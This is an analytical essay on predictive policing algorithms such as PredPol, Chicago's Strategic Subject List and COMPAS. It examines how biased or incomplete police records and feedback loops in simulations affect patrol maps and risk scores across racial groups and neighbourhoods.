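Before the burglary, the rate in this square is 0.02. The burglary adds $\theta\omega$, or 0.03, raising the rate to 0.05. The extra risk shrinks to 0.015 after a week and 0.0015 after a month, when the square is almost back to its background rate. Over time, the extra risk adds up to $\theta$, or 0.3 crimes.

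Training sets the values of $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$. The program starts with a guess for each and calculates how likely each recorded crime is to be a background crime or an aftershock of an earlier one. Suppose a second burglary follows a week after the first, when the background rate is 0.02 and the total rate is 0.035. The program treats the second burglary as 57 per cent background and 43 per cent aftershock. It uses these shares from all the crimes to calculate new values for the three parameters, and repeats the two steps until the values settle.

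In the trials the program ran at four every morning, using the previous 365 days of records. It ranked the squares and put the top 20 in each police division on a map for the next shift. The developers chose the 365 days and the size of the squares by judgement. The cut-off is also part of the code, and it can magnify a tiny difference between two squares by putting only one of them on the map.

PredPol's only inputs are the type, time and place of recorded crimes, so, as with the toy patrol program, no one can tell from the code alone where the patrols will go. Any racial pattern in the patrols must come from the records and from people of different races often living in different parts of a city. Crime may be more common in some of those parts, or the police may just record more of it there.

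The algorithm's predictions depend heavily on old crime records. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97 per cent of the squares on its map appeared again the next day, and 62 per cent were still there a month later. The figures for maps drawn by a police analyst were 27 and 3 per cent. The analyst followed recent crimes, while the algorithm mostly sent officers back to places with a long history of recorded crime and had no way to detect whether that history was skewed.

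### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

Testing whether police records are skewed requires a list of the crimes that actually happened, and for most crimes no such list exists. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) got around this by studying drug offences, because health surveys ask people about drug use whether or not the police have caught them.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, so the number of users mostly followed the number of residents. But drug arrests in the 2010 police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white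 and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. They counted how often it would have marked each square for extra patrols and looked at who lived there. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The algorithm would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

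In another run, they assumed that officers sent to a square would find 20 per cent more crime there, and added these crimes to the records. This created a feedback loop in which the algorithm's forecasts shifted increasingly towards the squares it had already picked.

All of this was a simulation. Oakland never sent out patrols based on these forecasts, and PredPol says it excludes drug offences from its predictions. The city had budgeted $158,400 over two years for the software, but the police reportedly cancelled the contract. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, an internal committee had found no credible evidence that PredPol reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

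In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, one objection Lum answered was that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This reply is reasonable. It leaves much room for error about individual squares, but only a very large error could account for a 200-fold difference.

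Critics also pointed out that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. She added that any police record will be uneven if police attention or residents' willingness to call varies between neighbourhoods.

I think this reply is too quick, because it matters how the police learn of a crime.

Officers discover most drug offences themselves, so the records of these *discovered* incidents largely reflect where police patrol. Burglaries and car thefts are mostly *reported* incidents, which enter the records because a victim called. Lum and Isaac write that predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime". That describes drug offences well, but victims can report a burglary whether or not police were patrolling nearby. Victim reports can also be skewed, and later simulations based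 on Bogotá have explored how, but the Oakland figures do not measure that skew.

### Records made during unlawful policing

Some police records are shaped by misconduct as well as being uneven. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for police forces that had used or developed predictive software around the time that official investigations or courts found them to be breaking the law or discriminating. They use "dirty data" for records that such conduct produced or influenced, including falsified statistics and arrests based on planted evidence.

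Police can also distort the records of crimes that victims report. In New York, some precinct commanders went to crime scenes and talked victims out of filing complaints, so that serious crime would appear to fall. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The department had begun working with PredPol before this became public, though nobody has shown that the software used those records.

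The team identified 13 jurisdictions. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the predictive system, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive. The team examined three places in detail.

In Chicago, the link is fairly direct. A 2015 report by the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that many police stops were unlawful and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. A federal investigation later found a pattern of unconstitutional force. During the same years, the police built a system that scored people largely on their arrest records.

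The evidence from New Orleans is less clear. Federal investigators reported in 2011 that the city's police had made unlawful stops and arrests, and that racial disparities in youth arrests were too severe to plausibly reflect offending alone. The next year the city began using software from the data company Palantir, which drew on police reports, calls for service and the cards officers filled in after stopping people. According to city documents, the victims and perpetrators it identified were overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that the old bias had carried over, but acknowledge other possible explanations. The city ended the contract in 2018.

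In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers. There is no evidence that the office ran its own predictive software. Four cities in the county did use or test such software, and some of them shared data with the sheriff. One of the four, Mesa, signed a three-year contract with PredPol in 2016, but it is unknown whether any of the sheriff's records reached the company.

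Richardson and colleagues documented an overlap in time and found that suspect records were available in nine places. They did not measure how those records affected any prediction. Doing so would require training a system with and without the suspect records and comparing the maps or scores, but neither the police nor the companies had released the data.

Police misconduct can raise or lower the number of crimes recorded in a neighbourhood. Unjustified stops add records where officers make them. But federal investigators found that the conduct of the Maricopa sheriff's office had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. A program trained on burglary reports from a neighbourhood with that distrust could send too few patrols there.

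### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago system, the Strategic Subject List, ranked people instead of places. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it to predict who would become, within 18 months, a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. This target does not distinguish people who need protection from people the police might want to arrest.

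The 2013 pilot list had 426 names. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, was on an early list of about 400. A police commander visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

Later versions covered far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), they scored everyone arrested at least once in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. The inputs included age at latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or an assault. One version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.

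Arrests determined who got a score and helped to set it. The list included people arrested for minor, non-violent offences but left out gunshot victims with no arrests, because the police had no identification number for people who were only victims. The model also did not account for what happened after an arrest, so someone acquitted in court could keep a score that the arrest had raised. The racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city, and Richardson and colleagues cite a finding that 56 per cent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score.

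Richardson and colleagues also cite an analysis in which more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. This contradicts the Chicago Office of Inspector General, which found that everyone with a score had been arrested. The findings probably differ because the published data counted only certain arrests, such as those for violence, weapons and drugs, so a person arrested for something else would appear never to have been arrested.

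Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared the 426 people in the pilot with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were just as likely to be shot, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the list helped produce the kind of record that would raise a person's score in later versions.

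Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the police department's data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed members. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, and the department shut the program down in November 2019.

### What the Los Angeles trial can show

PredPol's developers tested it in a randomised trial, so they have better evidence than most makers of such software. Between November 2011 and January 2013, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, an analyst and the algorithm each prepared a map with 20 boxes. A random draw decided which map officers received that day. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

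The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst. In the Southwest division, 4.7 per cent of the targeted crimes (burglary, car theft and theft from cars) fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers did not have its map. The analyst's boxes caught 2.1 per cent under the same conditions, and random boxes would have caught about 1 per cent. Mohler and colleagues also estimate that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. But these figures include only crimes in the police records. If victims in one neighbourhood rarely call the police, an algorithm can leave out that neighbourhood without lowering its score.

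Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined whom the police had arrested during the trial. The racial make-up of arrests was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 66 per cent of the analysed arrests on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. In Foothill, Latinos accounted for 69 per cent on both. Across the three divisions, the differences were well within what chance would produce.

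Inside the boxes, though, the number of arrests rose sharply:

| Division | All arrests, analyst / algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst / algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes inside boxes, analyst / algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 / 1,092 | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for unequal numbers of days) | 1,614 / 1,531 | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840 / 2,702 | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

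Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to more crime in the algorithm's boxes, and the last column supports this explanation. Still, people who lived in or passed through those boxes were exposed to about twice as many arrests, even though each division's total stayed about the same.

There were also too few arrests inside the boxes to rule out a moderate racial difference. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests there was 70 per cent on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days. Chance could easily explain that gap, but the figures are also consistent with a true gap of as much as 17 percentage points.

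More fundamentally, the trial compares the algorithm with police analysts, not with even-handed policing. If the analysts were already sending too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches, although only about 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public end in arrest. Because algorithm days and analyst days fed the same database, the trial could not have detected a slow drift in the records.

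The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulation. Lum and Isaac used drug incidents and compared the patrols with estimated drug use, whereas the trial used property crimes, which victims mostly report, and compared the arrests with those under an existing practice. Brantingham and colleagues think pessimism may be warranted if a department uses the same kind of model with arrests or with offences that officers choose whether to pursue.

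### How much misrecording it takes to shift the model

Brantingham argues in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that a biased officer can make a neighbourhood look more or less dangerous, depending on whom the officer meets. An officer who is prejudiced against a burglary victim may record the burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report. The burglary is then missing from the data, and the area gets fewer patrols. An officer who is prejudiced against a suspect may instead record a trespass as a burglary, and the area gets more patrols. Brantingham expects downgrading to be more common, since police learn of most property crimes from the public.

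To see how much this would matter, Brantingham simulated crimes at a single location, using the aftershock model with known values of $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$. Brantingham randomly deleted between 2 and 20 per cent of the 620 crimes in one simulated history, refitted the model and checked how far the estimates had moved, then did the same with crimes added. The estimates mostly stayed within the range that chance alone produces until about 20 per cent of the crimes were missing. Adding crimes had a noticeable effect sooner, at a little over 5 per cent.

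These thresholds are less reassuring than they look because bias, unlike chance error, pushes a location's ranking in the same direction every period. If two squares each average 20 burglaries a year and officers fail to record a tenth of those in square A, nobody could detect the omission from a single year's count. But square B will have the higher recorded count in about 60 per cent of years and square A in about 34 per cent, with ties in the rest. Across hundreds of squares, such a difference would steadily move patrols from one kind of neighbourhood to another.

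Brantingham also spread the errors evenly over time, and acknowledges that this is not particularly realistic. Real misrecording probably clusters around certain people and places. The simulation had only one location, so it could not show which squares would enter or leave the top 20. It also did not cover crimes that victims never report. Brantingham cites a national survey in which white victims were less likely to report crimes than Black and Latino victims, which would shift patrols towards Black and Latino areas. But Richardson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who think badly of their local police report less, which could shift patrols away from those areas.

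### The leaked predictions

For years, outsiders had PredPol's formula but had seen hardly any of its forecasts. Then reporters found millions of them on an unsecured server. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, compared more than 5.9 million of these predictions with census data on residents of the targeted areas.

In Los Angeles, the neighbourhoods where the software recommended the most patrols were poorer and more Latino than the city as a whole. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, it focused on neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. PredPol objected that the analysis rested on reports "found on the internet", though it accepted that the reports appeared to be its own. The company has also long argued that its data come mainly from victims and so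 do not reflect officers' prejudices.

The Markup showed who lived in the areas where PredPol predicted crime but, as with Rotterdam's risk scores, not whether the difference between groups was unfounded. Testing that would require a measure of burglary that does not depend on the police, like the drug survey in Oakland, but for individual city blocks.

In 2023 the same newsroom tested the software's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. It checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 against crimes later reported to the police, and fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a per cent. A prediction for one small box and one shift will nearly always miss. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where the algorithm clearly beat the analyst, 46 crimes fell inside roughly 4,700 boxes, about 1 per cent. The Plainfield figure shows how rarely an officer sent to a box would have found the predicted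 crime there, but showing that the software was no better than guessing would require a comparison with boxes chosen at random.

### Place-based prediction in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, one of the company's earliest customers, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, best known for its ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took over parts of the business and sells its own software for directing patrols.

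Kent, the first British police force to use PredPol, dropped it in 2018. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that 32 British forces had used geographic crime prediction. In August 2025 the UK government announced plans for a map of England and Wales showing where crime is likely to happen, with prototypes due by April 2026 and the full system by 2030. The planned inputs include police and council records, so the map's designers will face the same question of which crimes those records leave out.

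## Patrols that produce their own training data: simulations from two neighbourhoods to Baltimore

The feedback loop in Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation came from an assumption about how much crime extra patrols add to the records. The simulation showed that a neighbourhood can look more and more dangerous while the amount of crime there stays the same, but it did not show when such a loop will arise or how far it will go. Other researchers have tried to answer those questions with simulated cities, the first of which was small enough to solve with algebra.

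### One officer and two areas

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine a single officer who covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one at random, with a probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If A has 30 recorded crimes and B has 10, the officer has a 75 per cent chance of visiting A. The officer records any crime found there, while crimes in the other area go unrecorded. Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour.

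Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, so that the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either. The patrols ought to end up evenly split, but they don't. With records of 30 and 10, the next recorded crime has a 75 per cent chance of coming from A, simply because the officer goes there 75 per cent of the time. On average, then, a new record leaves the split where it was, and nothing pulls it towards half. Luck does move it, a lot at first and then less and less, as the records pile up and each new one makes up a smaller part of the total. The split finally settles at a value that is itself random. Its distribution depends only on the starting records, $n_A$ and $n_B$:

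$$\text{A's long-run share of patrols} \sim \text{Beta}(n_A,\, n_B)$$

With 30 starting records in A and 10 in B, A's share averages 75 per cent and nearly always ends between 60 and 90. Starting with 3 and 1 gives the same average, but the officer has a one in eight chance of ending up spending most days in B. If each area starts with a single record, every split is equally likely, so two cities with the same crime, software and starting records could end up with opposite patrol patterns.

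If the officer instead finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, A supplies 47.6 per cent of the new records when patrols are evenly split. A's share of patrols then falls. By the time A gets 40 per cent of patrols, it supplies only 37.7 per cent of new records. B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

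The proof shows how patrols are eventually divided but not how soon, and here the change is very slow. If each area starts with ten records, and ignoring chance, the officer must find about 30,000 crimes before B gets even twice as many patrols as A, which would take nearly 800 years at these rates of discovery.

Patrols converge on one area sooner when the difference in crime is larger. Discarding old records also speeds this up, because each new record then keeps its influence. PredPol did this in its trials by using only the last 365 days of records. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland areas, using the areas' starting records and estimated drug use, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of being deleted each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols had converged on the area with more crime, although its proportional share was only 56.7 per cent of them.

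### Adding the crimes that residents report

Police records also include calls from the public, which come in wherever the officer happens to be. Let $w_d$ be the weight of discovered incidents in the records and $w_r$ the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. If B has more crime than A, A's share of patrols now settles at a fixed value, whatever the starting records:

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa-\sqrt{(1+\kappa)^2-4\kappa\lambda^*}}{2}\,, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}$$

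Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rates at which residents report crimes, $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the rates at which the officer discovers them, and $\lambda^*$ is A's share of the reported crime. The quantity $\kappa$ measures the steadying effect of the reports relative to the strength of the feedback.

If the true crime rates are 10 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, and reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, then A's share of the crime, $\lambda^*$, is 1/3, and $\kappa$ is 0.15 divided by 0.05, or 3. A's share of the patrols, $x^*$, ends up at $2 - \sqrt{3}$, or about 27 per cent.

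A falls short because the number of crimes the officer discovers in B reflects both B's higher crime rate and the officer's more frequent presence there. Suppose the officer starts at the correct split, with a third of all days in A. On an average day A gains 0.05 records from reports and 0.017 from discoveries, while B gains 0.10 and 0.067. A therefore supplies only 28.6 per cent of the new records, and the share of days spent there keeps falling until it matches A's share of new records, at 26.8 per cent.

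The same formula gives A's share for other weights and rates:

| Weight on reported incidents | A's share of patrols, crime rates 10% and 20% | A's share of patrols, crime rates 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discoveries only) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 46% |
| 1 (reports only; the correct split) | 33% | 48% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports reduce the distortion without removing it, but the table also shows that it shrinks quickly. Where the two areas are nearly alike, giving reports a weight of a tenth turns a total collapse into an error of ten percentage points. A map of drug offences belongs near the top of the table because officers mostly discover these offences themselves, while a burglary map belongs near the bottom, provided that victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police.

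### Correcting the records before training

The team's remedy filters the discovered crimes that go into the software, without changing the software itself or filtering reported crimes. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A, discovered crimes from A will be nine times as common as those from B even when the true rates are equal. The department therefore keeps each discovered crime from A with a probability of 10 per cent, and each one from B with a probability of 90 per cent. A crime then has the same chance of entering the training data in either neighbourhood, since 0.9 × 0.1 for A equals 0.1 × 0.9 for B. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

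Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's published algorithm, again with two Oakland areas. Without the filter, the predicted rates varied wildly between runs of the same simulated year. Adding it left the rates noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct split.

To use the filter, a department would need to know how likely it was to patrol each area and which incidents its officers had discovered. The filter also relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, in proportion to what really happens. Suppose people drink in public equally often in A and B, but officers write up every open beer can in A and only half of them in B. The filter removes the effect of patrol frequency, but the records will still show twice as many offences in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption. They also aim to give each area the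 same share of the police as it has of the crime, a goal that a city might reasonably dispute.

### Victims who do not call the police

PredPol's defenders responded that the company trained its software on victims' reports, not on what patrols found. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that defence in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Their simulation left out patrols, which made a feedback loop impossible, so any error had to come from somewhere else.

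The researchers needed to know how often victims call the police in different parts of one city, and such figures are rare. Bogotá's chamber of commerce had collected them in a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 per cent in Usaquén to 33 per cent in two other districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and share of victims, then deleted the ones that nobody would have reported. They trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to pick the city's 50 most dangerous one-kilometre squares each day.

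The model picked about the right number of squares in every district when it was trained on all the crimes. When it was trained only on reported crimes, it picked on average 20.4 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims report. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where reporting is low, had to have 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it.

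The error did not fall along class lines. Usaquén, which lost the most hot spots, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts that got too many were middle and working class. The pattern could be quite different in other cities, since who calls the police varies.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the predictions by dividing each one by the district's reporting rate, so that 13 reports from Usaquén count as 100 crimes. The number of hot spots per district came out closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares, because scaling a whole district by one number doesn't account for where in the district the unreported crimes took place. In the simulation, the researchers knew the reporting rates exactly. Rates estimated from a real survey could be wrong, because surveys usually record where victims live, which is not always where the crime happened.

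Replacing the aftershock model with a plain moving average of past crimes in each square produced much the same errors. Since the two formulas differ but used the same records, the records look like the cause.

### Hot spots from random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) at the University of Southampton reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, they argue that PredPol's equation is built on the theory that one offence triggers others nearby, so the software will find clusters of crime whether or not they exist.

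The team scattered crimes evenly and at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Each crime had a 30 per cent chance of being recorded, and a higher chance in squares where the algorithm predicted more crime, because the police would go there. By day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although the true crime was still spread evenly. Some squares had a few busy days by chance, which drew the police, who then recorded more crime there. The team concluded that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data.

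The last experiment in the same paper undercuts this. When Chapman and colleagues ran the algorithm without any recording by police, it correctly treated the random crimes as background and no hot spots formed. They write that the reinforcement comes from the police dispatch that PredPol informs. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, make the natural reply that this experiment changed the data and left the model alone, so it counts against blaming the model. (They also object that only ten areas could receive police, which would produce hot spots under any ranking. But Chapman and colleagues describe an increase in recording that varies gradually across the grid.)

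The reply is right that the equation does not create hot spots by itself, but the algorithm still contributed to them. A program that sent officers to random squares would never have turned a few busy days into a lasting hot spot. The loop needed both an algorithm that followed the records and patrols that added to them. Its strength also depended on how much the patrols added. Consistent with the urn formula, the two groups of squares did not separate when Chapman and colleagues raised the ordinary recording rate and reduced the extra recording by police.

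They also ran a version with crime numbers resembling those of Kent, where police had used PredPol. The feedback loop was weaker because there were so few crimes per square, but the model also failed to settle on sensible estimates. The team calls the results on feedback inconclusive.

### Three ways of drawing the map in Baltimore

Measuring the algorithm's contribution requires changing the algorithm while keeping the patrols and records fixed. Semsar and colleagues did this with 207,447 crimes that Baltimore police recorded between 2019 and 2022, comparing PredPol with the hot-spot maps that police forces used before it. These maps place a small smooth bump on every past crime and add up the bumps, giving recent crimes no extra weight. One version used the past month of records, and another used a longer history, starting with a year.

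The simulation covered 300 days. Each day the program assigned officers to neighbourhoods, worked out which of that day's real crimes they would have detected, and added these to the records for the next day's map. The team ran the simulation in eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and records with or without reports from residents.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, averaged over the 300 days, in seven of the eight settings. It was also usually the fairest on average, with the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime in six settings, and in police presence alone in five. Critics of predictive policing rarely make this comparison, but a city that drops the software will probably go back to some other map, which may be worse.

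The averages hide a trend, though. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. Inequality also grew in more settings under PredPol than under the maps on most measures:

| Settings (out of 8) in which the gap grew | PredPol | Map of the past month | Map with longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
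| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also generally grew fastest, but the one-month map usually widened the racial gap in police presence faster. If these trends continued, PredPol would eventually lose its lead, but 300 days are too few to tell. Some of the gaps that narrowed might also have widened again with more time, because they narrowed only where patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. These gaps could close and then reopen in the opposite direction.

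Surprisingly, when PredPol used records of all crimes, patrols in most settings shifted over time towards White neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly White. When it used only records of aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Results also differed between algorithms using the same records. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

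These results rest on some strong assumptions. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50 per cent chance of detecting any given crime, so two officers detect 75 per cent and three detect 87.5 per cent. Residents report 40 per cent of crimes, whatever the crime and wherever they live, so the simulation leaves out the kind of error found in Bogotá. It also treats the city's police records as a complete list of crimes, which Semsar and colleagues admit is untrue. "Over-policed" here therefore means over-policed compared with the police's own records, so the shift towards White neighbourhoods doesn't contradict the Oakland study, which compared patrols with a health survey. If Baltimore's records already contained too many crimes from Black neighbourhoods, patrols that followed them would count as fair in this simulation.

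Another simulation from the same year also appears to show the direction of bias changing. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, used a neural network to place simulated patrols in Baltimore and Chicago. They report that crimes involving Black residents were less likely to be detected than those involving White residents in 2018 and vastly more likely in 2019. But their figures are inconsistent, and it would be unwise to rely on them. For Baltimore in 2019, the average ratio between the two detection rates is 15,714 in one table and about 0.09 in another that uses the same number of officers and the same detection radius. The network also retrained each month on all the recorded crimes, not just those its patrols had found, so the simulation had no feedback loop.

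### How strong the loop is in a real city

In these models, the police department partly decides whether patrols distort the training data. It can exclude what its officers discover from the data without changing the algorithm. That would break the feedback loop but would not correct the Bogotá error, because crimes that nobody reports are missing from the records whichever algorithm is used.

Nobody knows how large either problem is in a given city, because that depends on numbers that the simulations assume. The most important is how much crime a patrol adds to the records. Akpinar and colleagues mention a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which officers carried out 20,000 hot-spot patrols and made four arrests. Officers also record crimes without arresting anyone, so they may have discovered more than four, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a 50 per cent chance of detecting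 each crime in the neighbourhood. The loop is probably much weaker than in the Baltimore simulation for the crimes that PredPol said it predicted, but it could be strong for drugs, where a search can turn up an offence that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which none of these simulations includes. The Pittsburgh experiment reported a 34 per cent fall in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, while one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no clear reduction. If patrols deter offenders, recorded crime falls where officers go, and officers following the next map go elsewhere. That would work against a runaway loop, but it could also take patrols away from places where they were preventing crime. Officers' behaviour can also change the records. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crimes after news broke of police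 violence against an unarmed Black man.

A speaker at a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) said that randomised trials could help validate such models. A trial meant to detect a feedback loop would need a different design from the one in Los Angeles, where both methods fed the same database. Researchers could assign whole districts to one method for a year or more, keep the districts' records separate, and note whether each incident was discovered by police or reported to them. They could also send a few patrols to randomly chosen squares to learn what officers find in places the algorithm does not flag. Measuring crimes that officers don't discover and victims don't report would still require a survey of victims. Akpinar and colleagues estimate that a city would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas to correct a map square by square.

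## COMPAS: predicting reoffending from arrest records

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in 1998 and keeps the formula secret. By 2018 officials had used it to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Journalists obtained thousands of COMPAS scores and found out what happened to the people afterwards, but they never saw the code, whereas reporters in Rotterdam had the code and the trained model but never learned which welfare recipients had broken the rules.

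The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of them is about race. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on such tools, mentions questions about whether a parent was ever in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. But criminal history matters most, according to a company guide cited in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis's COMPAS report listed 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while he was on probation.

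COMPAS ranks each defendant against a comparison group and gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 reflects the defendant's rank in that group and does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

### What counts as reoffending

Courts rarely know whether a released defendant has committed another crime, only whether the police made an arrest. In a 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe counted people as reoffenders if they had "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing", a definition quoted in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A burglar who avoids arrest therefore counts as not having reoffended, while someone who is wrongly arrested and charged counts as a reoffender. Many offenders are never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures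 in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

Policing and charging practices can affect both the risk score and the rearrest data used to check it. Suppose two men buy drugs equally often, four times before they are scored and four times in the two years after. Police catch 30 per cent of such purchases in the first man's neighbourhood and 10 per cent in the second man's. On average, the first man has 1.2 arrests before scoring and the second has 0.4, so a program that counts arrests will usually give the first man the higher score. Over the next two years, the first man has a 76 per cent chance of at least one new arrest and the second a 34 per cent chance. Anyone who checks the scores against rearrests will conclude that the program ranked the men correctly, although they offended equally.

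How much this matters depends on the crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. Many researchers consider arrests a much more reliable measure of offending for violent crime, because the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches that of the attackers victims describe, and officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest.

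To test this, Fogliato and colleagues analysed nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or White. White offenders were arrested more often for every type of crime, though the difference was small for murder and rape:

| Offence | Incidents leading to arrest, White offenders | Incidents leading to arrest, Black offenders |
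|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police in each city arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of the state's assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes in places where most victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

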